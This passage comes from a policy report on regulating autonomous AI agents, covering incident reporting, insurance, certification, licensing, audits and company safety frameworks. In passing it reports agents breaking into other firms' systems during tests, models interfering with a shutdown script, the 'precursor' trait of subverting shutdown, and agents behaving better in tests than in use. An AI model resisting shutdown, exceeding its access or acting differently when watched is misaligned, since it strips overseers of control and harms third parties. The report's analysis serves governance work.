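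Article 73 of the EU AI Act would not normally cover a model under test, because it isn't a high-risk system on the market. But Article 55(1)(c) separately requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones, to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay", according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The provision doesn't specify a number of days.

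Commentators disagree about how far this duty reaches. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, suggests that the Act may not have required OpenAI to file its report. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, considers the Hugging Face break-in reportable but warns that future incidents may not be.

Some of the uncertainty probably comes from the Act's definition of a general-purpose model, which excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are on the market. A developer might therefore have to report a break-in by a released model but not the same break-in by an unreleased one, even though the unreleased model may have had less safety training. Regulators can still ask questions when the duty to report is unclear. In November, the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents,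 according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

Under EU cybersecurity law, manufacturers of digital products have had to report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting since 11 September 2026, according to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page. If an agent escaped through a flaw in another company's software, that company might therefore have to report the flaw, even if the agent's developer didn't have to report anything about the agent.

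### Too many reports

A common objection to a broad duty is that it would overwhelm the authorities with trivial reports. If 10,000 firms ran an agent like the invoice agent and reported every wrong payment, a regulator would receive 100,000 reports a month. The European Commission defends limiting the duty to serious incidents as a way to filter out reports that need no action.

Experience in aviation suggests that a large number of reports can be useful if investigators classify the causes consistently. But *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) cautions that collecting reports doesn't reduce risk by itself and that the analysis of AI incidents is still at an early stage. Ezell and colleagues also worry that regulators may lack the expertise to analyze incidents.

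A reporting threshold that includes potential harm is better than one based on actual harm alone. Under NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity law for essential and important organisations, an incident is significant if it has caused or is capable of causing severe disruption to services. A similar rule for agents would capture serious near misses and leave out small errors, such as a mistaken $300 payment. Firms could report small errors as a monthly total, which would be enough to reveal a sudden rise after a model update.

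Short deadlines can also lower the quality of reports, since a developer may know very little after 72 hours. All three laws sensibly allow for this, as the EU accepts an incomplete first report and the two states let developers amend theirs.

### Legal exposure and secrecy

Companies may also hesitate to record what went wrong if a claimant could use the record against them. Ezell and colleagues note that uncertainty about liability discourages full reporting. In the United States, pilots can report safety problems confidentially to NASA, and the aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that they report promptly. AI law has weaker protections. According to act legal, the Commission states that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. In New York, a violation of the RAISE Act doesn't by itself give private parties a right to sue, according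 to the text from the New York State Senate. Lawmakers could go further and waive the reporting penalty for honest mistakes in a prompt report, while still letting victims claim compensation for the harm.

Confidentiality makes companies more willing to report, but it limits what others can learn. California and New York both exempt incident reports from public records requests. CalMatters (2025) reports that California's legislature and governor will see them, possibly with trade secrets removed, although the statute permits but does not require officials to pass them on. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* finds it unclear what consequences the reports will have. The public will get anonymised annual summaries, starting in 2027 in California and 2028 in New York. Because there are so few frontier developers, officials may have to keep the summaries vague to avoid identifying any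 of them.

Security is a good reason to withhold the details of an attack until the developer has fixed the flaw, but a much weaker one afterwards, when other developers could use those details to check their own agents for the same problem. Ezell and colleagues suggest partial public release, which could mean publishing the causes of an incident after the fix and leaving out users' data.

Secrecy also makes it harder to find out who has failed to report. ARI, an advocacy group, points out in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement depends on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Industry resists stronger rules. A California State Assembly committee found that removing the reporting system from a bill on AI in critical infrastructure appeared to have addressed the opponents'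 main concern.

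## Insurance, certificates and licences

Governments, banks and customers can set conditions that a firm must meet before its agent starts work, such as insurance, a certificate from an outside tester or a licence. A duty to report, by contrast, begins only once something has gone wrong.

Compulsory insurance is the most familiar of these, because most countries already require it of drivers. It pays victims even when the person at fault has no money, and riskier drivers pay more for it. A similar rule for agents would have to specify who buys the policy, how much it must cover and whose losses count. The invoice agent's errors mostly cost the firm itself, and lawmakers have little reason to make a firm insure against its own losses. They have a better reason when an agent can harm outsiders, such as the companies whose systems AI agents broke into during tests in 2026.

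### Pricing the invoice agent

An insurer bases its premium on the loss it expects. In Setting C, the invoice firm loses $12,400 a month, or $148,800 a year. In Setting B, where a clerk catches 90% of the errors in large payments, it loses $40,800 a year. If the insurer wants claims to use up 60% of its premiums, with the rest covering its costs, capital and profit, it divides each expected loss by 0.6 to set the premium.

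| Setting | Expected yearly loss | Yearly premium |
|---|---|---|
| A: clerk approves every payment | $14,880 | $24,800 |
| B: clerk approves payments above $1,000 | $40,800 | $68,000 |
| C: nobody approves payments | $148,800 | $248,000 |

Moving from Setting B to Setting C would raise the premium by $180,000 a year and save about 160 hours of the clerk's time. The move would save the firm money only if the clerk's time cost more than $1,125 an hour. The premium therefore rises with autonomy, even though the insurer has never used a scale to measure it.

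The insurer does need to know whether the clerk is really checking. If the clerk in Setting B approved everything, claims would rise to $148,800, more than twice the premium. At a catch rate of 60%, the right premium would be $128,000. An insurer could ask the firm to plant false payments every month, as described earlier, and set the premium by how many the clerk catches.

The firm would be unwise to insure its ordinary errors, because it expects ten every month and a policy that covered them would return only 60 cents of each dollar the firm paid in premiums. With a $20,000 deductible (the part of each claim that the policyholder bears), the firm would pay for all of these errors itself, because the agent in Setting C can't send more than that in one payment. The premium would then depend on rare, large failures, which are much harder to price.

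### When every policyholder fails at once

Insurance works best when policyholders have accidents at different times. Suppose 1,000 firms run the same agent in Setting C under policies that cover every error. If the errors are independent, total claims will usually fall within about 1% of $148.8 million a year, and the insurer can easily pay them from $248 million in premiums.

If the vendor releases a faulty update that misdirects every payment for a month, one firm loses $2.48 million, which is ten years of premiums. If all 1,000 firms install the update, they lose $2.48 billion, and pooling doesn't help because every firm in the pool has the same loss at once. Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, gives the example of an AI vision system on a production line that passes an entire defective run, so one mistake produces thousands of identical claims.

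Insurers also have little loss history to price such an event from. A faulty update of this kind adds about $41,000 to the yearly premium if it hits a given firm once in 100 years, and about $207,000 if it hits once in 20 years. Nobody has the data to tell which rate is right, and the agent's record in ordinary months provides almost no evidence either way.

The insurer can do more about how long the fault lasts. If every firm reviewed its agent's payments daily, each would lose about $124,000 before somebody noticed, and the total of $124 million would equal half a year's premiums. If the vendor also sent the update to 50 firms first and waited a day, the total loss would be about $6.2 million. An insurer might care more about these two precautions than about whether the agent gets 1 invoice in 200 wrong or 1 in 300.

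This is also a better reason than the ordinary error rate to charge more for autonomy. In Setting B, about 20 large payments, all going to the wrong place, would reach the clerk on the first day, and even a fairly careless clerk would probably notice.

### What insurers excluded in 2026

Until recently, many business insurance policies covered AI losses only because they did not exclude them. Coverage lawyers call this "silent AI", according to Lyons, who compares it to the "silent cyber" of twenty years ago, when insurers found they were paying for hacking losses they had never priced. They then excluded those losses from ordinary policies and sold separate cyber insurance.

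The same thing may now be happening with AI. In January 2026, the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which drafts the standard forms behind most US general liability policies, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) describes three. The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", which includes harms such as defamation. Another removes cover only for personal and advertising injury, and the third applies to injury and damage from a company's products or completed work.

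The insurer Berkley went further with an "absolute" exclusion for three other kinds of policy, which protect directors, professionals and the managers of benefit plans. It rules out claims over the use or development of AI, a company's AI policies and procedures, and even a failure to recognise content that someone else made with AI.

It is unclear how many insurers will adopt such exclusions. In July, one of the people who wrote the ISO forms told Insurance Journal that he didn't know how many had adopted them. Alana McMullin, a lawyer quoted in the same article, had seen more insurers filing to use the forms and expected rapid adoption. But she thought some would prefer to charge extra for the risk, since a policy with a broad exclusion is harder to sell. John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, warned that a broad exclusion could cause "real confusion and uncertainty",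 as Saini (2026) reports in *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*.

The ISO exclusions apply regardless of how autonomous the AI system is. Their definition of generative AI, quoted in Big "I"'s *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, covers any machine-learning system that can create content or responses. That includes both a system that wrote a leaflet an employee checked line by line and an agent that ran all night unsupervised. The exclusions apply to harm "arising out of" generative AI, and courts will have to decide how broadly to read that phrase. If an agent orders the wrong bolts and a shelf later collapses on a customer, the insurer and the shop may disagree about whether the injury arose out of AI or out of bad shelving.

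The ISO forms change very little for the invoice firm, because general liability insurance covers injuries and physical damage, not payments to the wrong supplier. Berkley's exclusion could matter more, for instance if shareholders sued the firm's directors for letting an agent pay out $2.48 million a month without review.

### AIUC-1

Some companies see the gap as a business opportunity. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) launched publicly in July 2025 with $15 million from investors. Goldman (2025), in *Who covers the damage when an AI agent goes rogue?*, describes its plan to combine a standard for agents, called AIUC-1, with independent audits and liability insurance. Agents that pass the audit could be insured on better terms, as cars with airbags are.

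The AIUC-1 standard has more than 50 controls in six areas, including security, reliability and accountability, according to Zeltser's *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*. An accredited auditor collects evidence once a year, and AIUC tests the agent every quarter. The voice-software company ElevenLabs was the first to obtain an insurance policy backed by the standard. The policy covers what its voice agents do for customers. Insurtech Insights' *ElevenLabs Secures AI Agent Insurance with AIUC-1 Certification* reports that certification involves more than 5,000 simulated attacks. Since June 2026, companies listed in a public registry of cloud-security assessments have been able to display the certification there, under an arrangement that the non-profit Cloud Security Alliance (2026) announced.

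A buyer still has to read an AIUC-1 certificate closely. The standard doesn't define "AI agent", so the vendor decides which product to submit, and with which tools and data. A vendor could get an agent certified that only drafts payments and then sell one that sends them. Joshi, Finin and colleagues (2026) add in *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* that AIUC-1 sets objectives without prescribing how to meet them. One control is to "prevent unauthorized AI agent actions". The invoice firm could try to meet it with a sentence in the prompt or with a limit at the bank. The bank limit would be far stronger.

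Zeltser is most concerned about incentives. AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that certification makes possible. The vendor also chooses and pays its auditor. Zeltser compares this to credit ratings before 2008, when companies paid the agencies that rated them and the ratings were often too generous. AIUC's founders reply that they would lose money if certified agents caused losses. Their reply is fair to the extent that AIUC bears those losses itself. If a partner insurer carried most of the risk while AIUC earned fees on each certificate and policy, AIUC would have much less incentive to be strict.

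A rival startup called Harbor would rely less on a yearly audit. It has raised $10 million to monitor every agent a company runs, block bad actions and insure the remaining risk, according to Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026). Such an insurer could see the firm move from Setting B to Setting C and raise the premium the same day. It would also see the firm's invoices, and a fault in its monitor could affect all its customers at once.

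### Insurers as regulators

AIUC's chief executive, Rune Kvist, thinks insurers could do some of the work of a regulator. He told Goldman that top-down regulation is hard to get right and that AI companies are already retreating from voluntary commitments, whereas insurance rewards anyone who reduces risk. Insurers have played this role before, helping to develop safety testing for electrical appliances and crash tests for cars. They can also change their requirements faster than a legislature can, and AIUC reviews its standard every quarter, according to Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained*. Kvist, who predicts a market worth $500 billion by 2030, has an obvious interest in the argument, but premiums do give firms a reason to reduce risk. In the invoice example, the firm's incentive to keep its clerk is worth $180,000 a year.

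But an insurer can refuse to cover a risk, as the 2026 exclusions show, and then it has no influence over the agent. If a law required insurance for agents that no insurer would cover, it would in effect ban them. Lawmakers could avoid this by having the state cover losses above some amount, though taxpayers would then bear the worst risks while the AI companies kept the profits.

An insurer also has no financial reason to prevent losses it doesn't have to pay. If a policy pays at most $1 million, the insurer pays the same for a loss of $2.48 million as for one of $1 million. It pays nothing for harms that nobody claims for, such as a hiring agent's slight bias against thousands of applicants who never learn why they were rejected.

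Insurers also need claims experience to set good prices, and they have little of it. A study by the insurance broker Gallagher, cited by Insurance Journal, found that AI-related lawsuits rose by 978% from 2021 to 2025. But McMullin says most AI litigation so far has concerned matters such as intellectual property, privacy and discrimination, so insurers can learn little from it about how much more an agent costs when nobody approves its actions.

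Insurers therefore look like useful regulators where losses are frequent, measurable and lead to claims, as with payment errors. They are much less suited to rare disasters, where they have no data and their liability stops at the policy limit.

### The autonomy certificate, step by step

An insurer charges for autonomy but doesn't cap it. Feng, McDonald and Zhang propose an autonomy certificate that would cap it by stating the highest level at which a particular agent may run, given its model, prompts, tools and operating environment.

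The developer first chooses a level and writes an autonomy case, an argument with evidence that the agent will behave at that level and no higher. The idea comes from safety cases, which argue that a system is safe in a given setting. For the invoice agent in Setting B, an autonomy case for Level 4 might contain:

- **Objective:** no payment above $1,000 leaves the firm without the clerk's approval.
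- **Argument:** the agent's bank credential cannot authorise a larger payment, and only the clerk's can.
- **Evidence:** the bank's written rules, and a record of test payments that it refused.
- **Scope:** one named model, prompt and set of tools, with a connection to one bank.

The developer then gives the case to a third party, along with a working copy of the agent on a private system. The third party runs its own tests and issues the certificate if the agent meets the objectives. Otherwise, the developer has to revise the agent, the case or both. The certificate is stored with the agent's other data, where other developers and agents can read it. A bank could then refuse to connect to an agent without one.

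When a change to the agent or its environment invalidates the certificate, the developer must submit an updated agent and autonomy case, though *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* allows a faster review of small changes.

The paper also suggests that certificates could help testers focus on the skills that matter at each level. A tester might concentrate on long-term planning in a Level 5 agent, and on whether a Level 3 agent asks for advice at the right moments. Certificates could also help people combine agents. A team of only Level 1 agents would get nothing done, because each would be waiting for someone to give it work.

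### Who would issue it, and how it could fail

The paper names government agencies such as the UK AI Security Institute, non-profits such as METR, and companies as possible issuers. A government agency has the most authority but would struggle to examine every firm's invoice agent. METR needed three people for six days at OpenAI to investigate a single incident. Companies could hire enough testers but would face the conflicts of interest that Zeltser sees in AIUC-1. Companies could do the testing while a public body accredits them and repeats a sample of their tests.

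Certificates are also hard to support with evidence, because the developer must show that the agent never exceeds its level, and a test can cover only some situations. Suppose the agent relied on its prompt to follow the $1,000 threshold, and it asked for approval in all 1,000 test cases. Its true failure rate could still plausibly be as high as 3 in 1,000, which would mean about one unapproved large payment a month. An agent might also behave better in tests than in use. There is no agreed standard test. The authors suggest assisted evaluation, but it depends on a success threshold they leave open.

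Frequent updates may be the most serious practical difficulty. If the invoice firm adjusts its prompt every week and each review takes two weeks, the agent will never have a valid certificate. AIUC avoids this only by testing quarterly and allowing changes between tests, so an agent updated weekly will change about 13 times before it is tested again.

Limits like the bank's could avoid both problems. If the bank refuses any payment above $1,000 that the clerk hasn't approved, a new model or prompt can't change that. The issuer could certify the approval gate and the agent's permissions, and require renewal only when those change. A few well-chosen tests of the bank's software would also be more convincing than thousands of tests of the model. This wouldn't work for agents restrained only by the model, but they probably shouldn't get a certificate.

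A valid certificate can still mislead, because the agent keeps its level even if the clerk stops reading or the firm raises the threshold. The certificate should therefore record the threshold and list any increase as a reason for renewal.

Requiring a renewed certificate for each increase in autonomy could be the most useful part of the scheme, because somebody would have to decide on the increase and sign the decision. Joshi and colleagues describe a common pattern in financial services, in which a firm introduces an agent cautiously and then gradually relaxes its confirmation requirements. The agent ends up able to take high-risk actions under controls meant for a pilot project, although nobody ever decided that it should.

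### Licences for developers, agents and deployers

A certificate becomes something like a licence when the law forbids running an agent without it. Lawmakers could license the company that builds the model, each agent, or the firm that runs it. If they licensed developers, there would be few applicants and the licences would stay valid through most updates, but the authority would not know whether a particular firm has a clerk. If they licensed each agent, the authority could check for a clerk, but it would have to process thousands of applications and would have the same trouble with renewals. Firms that run agents in some fields already need licences, so their supervisors could add conditions about agents.

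In April 2026, three US federal banking supervisors issued guidance on how banks should manage the risks of their models. Joshi and colleagues note that the guidance leaves out generative and agentic AI but holds each bank responsible for governing them.

Most licensing proposals concern developers. In May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a US Senate committee that a new agency should license AI work above a certain level of capability and be able to revoke licences. Gary Marcus, a psychologist and AI critic, also called for an AI agency at the hearing.

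China already has something close to a licence for some services. Under its interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, a provider whose public service could influence opinion or mobilise people must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm. The measures don't apply to companies that use AI only internally, so an internal agent that pays invoices by itself doesn't need registration, even though a public chatbot that only talks may.

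### Illinois's yearly audits

Illinois chose audits instead of licences. Its governor signed SB 315 in July 2026, after the House passed it 110 to 0 and the Senate 52 to 5, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. DLA Piper (2026) calls it the first state law to require third-party audits.

Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) explains how the audits will work. They apply to "large frontier developers", which the Act defines by the same computing power and revenue thresholds as the laws in California and New York. Each developer must hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies, whichever is later. The auditor needs access to people with technical expertise in frontier safety. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result.

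The auditor can see everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published, though the developer may forbid copying or note-taking. The auditor's report must describe any material departures from the law, the reasons for them and the developer's internal controls. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report.

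These independence rules are stricter than the arrangements behind AIUC-1. But the audit checks whether a company has substantially complied with the Act, mainly whether it has published a safety framework and followed it. A developer with a modest framework could pass more easily than one that sometimes failed to meet an ambitious framework. An unfavourable report doesn't by itself take a model off the market. The state attorney general can seek fines, with the same maximums as in New York.

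Suitable auditors may also be scarce at first. Latham & Watkins expects that financial auditors will lack expertise in AI safety, and that safety researchers will lack formal audit experience or sufficient independence. Ties are common because the field is small. For example, one of AIUC's early investors is a co-founder of Anthropic.

### Should anyone build fully autonomous agents?

Some researchers think the highest level of autonomy shouldn't be available even with a licence. In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not Be Developed*, Mitchell and colleagues (2025) at Hugging Face examine values such as safety, privacy and accuracy at each level of autonomy, and conclude that risks to people grow as users cede more control. They see many foreseeable harms from full autonomy and no clear benefit. One of their examples is a false alarm in 1980, when US computers indicated that more than 2,000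 Soviet missiles were approaching. People checked the warning against other systems and found that it was wrong.

Their definition of full autonomy differs from Level 5 on the five-role scale. They call an agent fully autonomous if it can write and run its own code beyond limits that people set in advance. The invoice agent in Setting C can't write code, so they would rate it lower, even though nobody approves its payments. A coding agent that can run whatever it writes on a user's computer comes much closer, and many people already use one with automatic approval switched on. A ban would have to specify which limits count. If a well-built sandbox counts as a limit, most careful deployments would remain legal.

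*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* would allow Level 5 agents in a few cases, such as closed environments, but it also questions how much safer Level 4 is. For example, a Level 5 agent that can earn money by itself poses similar risks to a Level 4 agent that needs only one click of approval to do the same.

The approval experiments described earlier strengthen this reply, since people often approved actions they should have refused. A ban on full autonomy could produce many agents with a nominal approver, and a firm that believed a person was in control might neglect its other safeguards. Still, even an inattentive approver slows an agent down and may notice when everything goes wrong at once. The missile alarm example supports a narrower rule, that no agent should take a catastrophic and irreversible action without a person's decision. This rule is easier to defend than a general ban on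 full autonomy, and it would also apply to agents that can't write code.

### The Sanders and Casar bill

In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a much broader prohibition, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It has not become law, and Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, considers it unlikely to pass Congress. The bill would pause development of the most advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules. Such systems would then need federal approval before deployment, effectively a licence. Some violations could carry up to 20 years in prison.

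*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, from Sanders and Casar, would permanently ban superintelligence. A system counts as superintelligence if it matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or could easily be modified to do so. It also counts if it can plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The bill would also ban systems with certain "precursor" traits. These appear to include the ability to subvert shutdown commands, since Common Dreams reports that the bill would prohibit programs that have it.

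These are tests of capability, so a system that could defeat a shutdown command would be illegal even if a person approved its every action, while an agent without that ability could run unsupervised for a year. This choice makes sense because approval gates and off-switches offer little protection against a system that can get around them. But capability is hard to define narrowly. Several models interfered with a shutdown script in tests as early as 2025, so a strict reading could cover products that people have used for years. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026) makes this objection, pointing out that the sponsors attribute the banned traits to AI already in use. Supporters could reply that they want a pause because existing AI already shows these traits.

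Marcus, who still wants an AI agency, opposes the Sanders-Casar bill. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (Marcus, 2026), he accepts that a temporary pause, perhaps lasting years, may be necessary, but considers a permanent ban by one country excessive. Several employees of leading AI companies support the bill, including a safety researcher at OpenAI.

### Which measures depend on autonomy

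| Measure | Trigger | Does autonomy matter? | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insurance premium | Expected loss | Indirectly, if less review means larger losses | Voluntary |
| ISO exclusions | Harm arising out of generative AI | No | Optional for insurers |
| AIUC-1 | A vendor's decision to seek certification | Not as a trigger | In use, voluntary |
| Autonomy certificate | The level at which a developer wants to run an agent | Yes | Proposal |
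| China's registration | A public service that could influence opinion | No | In force |
| SB 315 audit | Computing power and revenue | No | From 2028 |
| Ban on fully autonomous agents | Writing and running code beyond set limits | Yes | Proposal |
| Sanders and Casar bill | Capability, including "precursor" traits | No | Bill |

The two measures triggered directly by an agent's level of autonomy are proposals from researchers. None of the laws in the table would stop the invoice firm from moving its agent from Setting A to Setting C, or require the firm to tell anyone. An insurer might object if the firm has a policy that makes the clerk's approval a condition of cover.

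## Are the steps concrete enough to bind anyone?

The laws described so far let the invoice firm move from Setting B to Setting C, but some published schemes advise against such a move or attach conditions to it. Whether those conditions would constrain the firm depends on their wording and on what happens if the firm ignores them.

A rule is binding, in the sense used here, if it passes a five-part test:

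1. **Trigger.** Two assessors working separately would agree on whether the rule applies.
2. **Duty.** The rule specifies what somebody must do.
3. **Duty-holder.** It names the person or organisation that must do it.
4. **Evidence.** An outsider can check whether they did.
5. **Consequence.** Something happens to them if they didn't.

The test is so strict that a legal duty to drive with reasonable care would fail the first part. That duty still binds drivers because courts have been deciding what it means for a century, but nobody has yet done the same for AI agents.

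A statute that carries heavy fines can still be vague about where one level of autonomy ends and the next begins. A company's internal rule can define that boundary exactly without having any legal force.

### How the EU AI Act sorts systems

The EU AI Act classifies systems largely by purpose. It bans a few uses, such as social scoring. The high-risk category covers safety components in regulated products and systems for listed purposes in eight areas, including education, employment and law enforcement. Only transparency rules apply to chatbots and some other systems, and most systems have no rules specific to their type. General-purpose models have separate rules, which depend largely on computing power.

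A recruitment agent is therefore high-risk even if a recruiter approves every rejection, while the invoice agent isn't, even in Setting C. Autonomy matters only once a system is high-risk, when Article 14 requires human oversight to be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". Providers that ignore this requirement will risk fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. But the article doesn't define levels of autonomy. If the provider of a recruitment agent removed the recruiter's approval, it would have to strengthen oversight in some other way, and two competent lawyers could disagree about how much.

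Official guidance has done little to fill this gap. The EU's AI Office had published nothing specifically on agents by early 2026, and US banking supervisors left agentic AI out of their April guidance. Joshi and colleagues cite a new initiative on agent standards at NIST, the US standards institute, as a sign that the work is unfinished. Most other governments are no further along. The World Internet Conference found that fewer than 30% of the 24 countries it assessed had relatively stable arrangements for limiting permissions and controlling deployment.

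### OpenAI's "long-range autonomy"

The companies that build the most advanced models publish their own safety frameworks, which call for extra safeguards when a model reaches certain thresholds. California's SB 53 legally requires large developers to publish such a framework and follow it. A dispute in February 2026 showed that much can still depend on the exact wording.

GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model OpenAI rated as "high" risk for cybersecurity. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that OpenAI's framework requires such models to have safeguards against deception and sabotage of safety research. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused the company of releasing the model without them. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only when high cyber risk came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability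 to work independently for extended periods. It believed the model lacked that ability.

OpenAI conceded that the wording of its framework was "ambiguous". It also had no definitive test for long-range autonomy, so it relied on proxy tests and the judgement of its own experts. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI couldn't prove the model lacked this ability, since an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already led benchmarks for autonomous tasks. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, read the same documents and did not find them ambiguous.

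This rule specified who had to comply and carried possible fines, but OpenAI and its critics disagreed about whether it applied. OpenAI, which would have borne the cost of the safeguards, had also written the trigger for them, interpreted it and run the tests. California's attorney general would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

### Anthropic's thresholds

Anthropic's framework originally committed the company to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* calls this a "binary trigger". Anthropic dropped the commitment on 24 February 2026.

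The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains the change as a response to a collective action problem. If a careful developer pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. For each threshold, the policy now lists one set of safeguards that Anthropic plans to adopt whatever its competitors do, and a second, more ambitious set for the whole industry. The company says of the second set of safeguards that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It has made some further commitments that depend on competitors doing the same. Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit, but this does not require it to pause.

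One of the thresholds concerns systems with extensive access to sensitive assets and "moderate capacity for autonomous, goal-directed operation and subterfuge". The policy doesn't define "moderate". The threshold for AI research is much more exact, and models can reach it in either of two ways:

- They could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost.
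- The company can "observe or expect double the rate of progress" in AI capabilities, and automated research is a plausible cause of much of the increase.

Doubling the rate of progress means making two years' progress in one. If computing power and algorithmic efficiency each normally tripled in a year, for a combined ninefold gain, the doubled rate would produce a gain of about 81-fold. The baseline is the fastest rate of progress sustained over at least three generations of models without significant help from AI.

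Anthropic had to correct even this definition five weeks after the February version. Readers couldn't tell whether it meant doubling progress or doubling researchers' productivity, which doesn't necessarily double progress.

The word "expect" still leaves room for disagreement. In an amended securities filing of 10 November 2026, Anthropic said it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. An assessor who looked only at current models might have decided otherwise. Here the looser wording favoured caution, because it let the company declare the threshold met earlier.

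The declaration matters less than it would have under the old policy. Anthropic's plans at this threshold include central logs of all critical AI development work, ambitious security research, and risk reports with outside review. It describes its safety roadmap as a set of public goals rather than hard commitments. SB 53 may do little to change this, since Anthropic calls the policy voluntary and addresses the law's requirements in separate documents.

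### Two Chinese pacts

On 4 November 2026, 20 Chinese organisations released a "self-discipline" convention on AI agents. A state research institute led the group, which included Huawei, Alibaba and Tencent. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Tech Giants and State Academy Issue National Self-Discipline Pact* (2026) lists eight measures, such as building trust systems for agents, strengthening security and protecting users. Other measures promote the industry, such as speeding up the use of agents in manufacturing. The founding companies agreed to oversight by industry associations and the public. ChinaTechNews reports no autonomy levels or penalties, so it is hard to tell what would count as breaking the convention.

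In August, the Payment and Clearing Association of China issued a narrower but more concrete pact for its members, which include commercial banks and all major licensed payment companies. Yicai Global's *China's Payment, Clearing Association Issues Pact to Prevent Risks From Agentic Payments* reports that members should file records with the association before launching agent payments, carry out security tests and set transaction limits. They must also sign agreements with users about who is liable, and they bear primary responsibility for users' funds.

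Members should also have a "tiered and classified management regime", but Yicai Global doesn't report where one tier ends and the next begins. An analyst quoted in the article divides the development of agent payments into three steps. In the first, the agent only assists. In the second, it starts payments under preset conditions, and in the third, it starts them under general conditions. The small payments in Setting B seem to fit the second step, as does the invoice agent in Setting C, which can pay only listed suppliers within fixed caps. The firm could therefore stop reviewing large payments without moving up a step.

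### The test applied

The table shows the results of applying the test to the main schemes and laws covered so far. "Partly" means that a text settles some cases but leaves others to the reader, or to the party it is meant to govern. The World Economic Forum quotations come from Joshi and colleagues' summary of its approach. OpenAI's 2023 white paper and the work of Chan and colleagues have no levels to test.

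| Scheme or law | Decisive words or condition | Trigger | Duty | Duty-holder | Evidence | Consequence | Depends on autonomy? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World Economic Forum | Oversight "proportional to the autonomy it is granted" | No | Partly | Partly | Partly | None | Yes |
| IMDA | "making a payment above a predefined amount" | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly | None | Yes |
| Australian Signals Directorate | "graduated autonomy" | No | Partly | Partly | Partly | None | Yes |
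| NCSC | Failure would exceed the organisation's own risk tolerance | No | Partly | Partly | Partly | None | Partly |
| MSD, highest levels | Policy-enforcing software must come first | Partly | Yes | Yes | Internal only | Agent can't launch | Yes |
| Dayos | Severity, reversibility and feasibility of review | Partly | Yes | Yes | Internal only | Agent may not act | No, the tier sets the autonomy |
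| Autonomy certificate | Agent stays at or below its certified level | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly | No valid certificate | Yes |
| AIUC-1 | "prevent unauthorized AI agent actions" | No | Partly | Yes | Yes | No certificate | No |
| OpenAI's framework | "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy | No | Partly | Yes | Partly | Fines under SB 53 | Yes |
| Anthropic's policy | "observe or expect double the rate of progress" | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly | None fixed | Only indirectly |
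| EU AI Act, Article 14 | "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use" | No | Partly | Yes | Yes | Fines, once in force | Yes |
| SB 53 and RAISE Act, incident reports | "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision" | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly | Fines | In one clause |
| SB 315, audits | Computing power and revenue | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Fines | No |
| China's registration rules | A public service that could influence opinion | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Legal penalties | No |
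| Sanders and Casar bill | "precursor" traits | No | Yes | Yes | Partly | Prison for some violations, if passed | No |
| Chinese agent pact | Oversight by associations and the public | No | Partly | Yes | Partly | None reported | No |
| Chinese payments pact | "tiered and classified management regime" | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | None reported | Unclear |

Only the Illinois audit law, SB 315, passes all five parts, and its trigger doesn't depend on autonomy. None of the steps that do depend on autonomy fully passes the first part. Lawmakers can count computing operations and dollars of revenue fairly easily, but an agent's autonomy depends on what people like the clerk actually do.

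Some of these grades are debatable. IMDA's trigger is exact once a firm has chosen an amount, because anyone can then tell which payments need approval. It is graded only "partly" because the firm may choose any amount.

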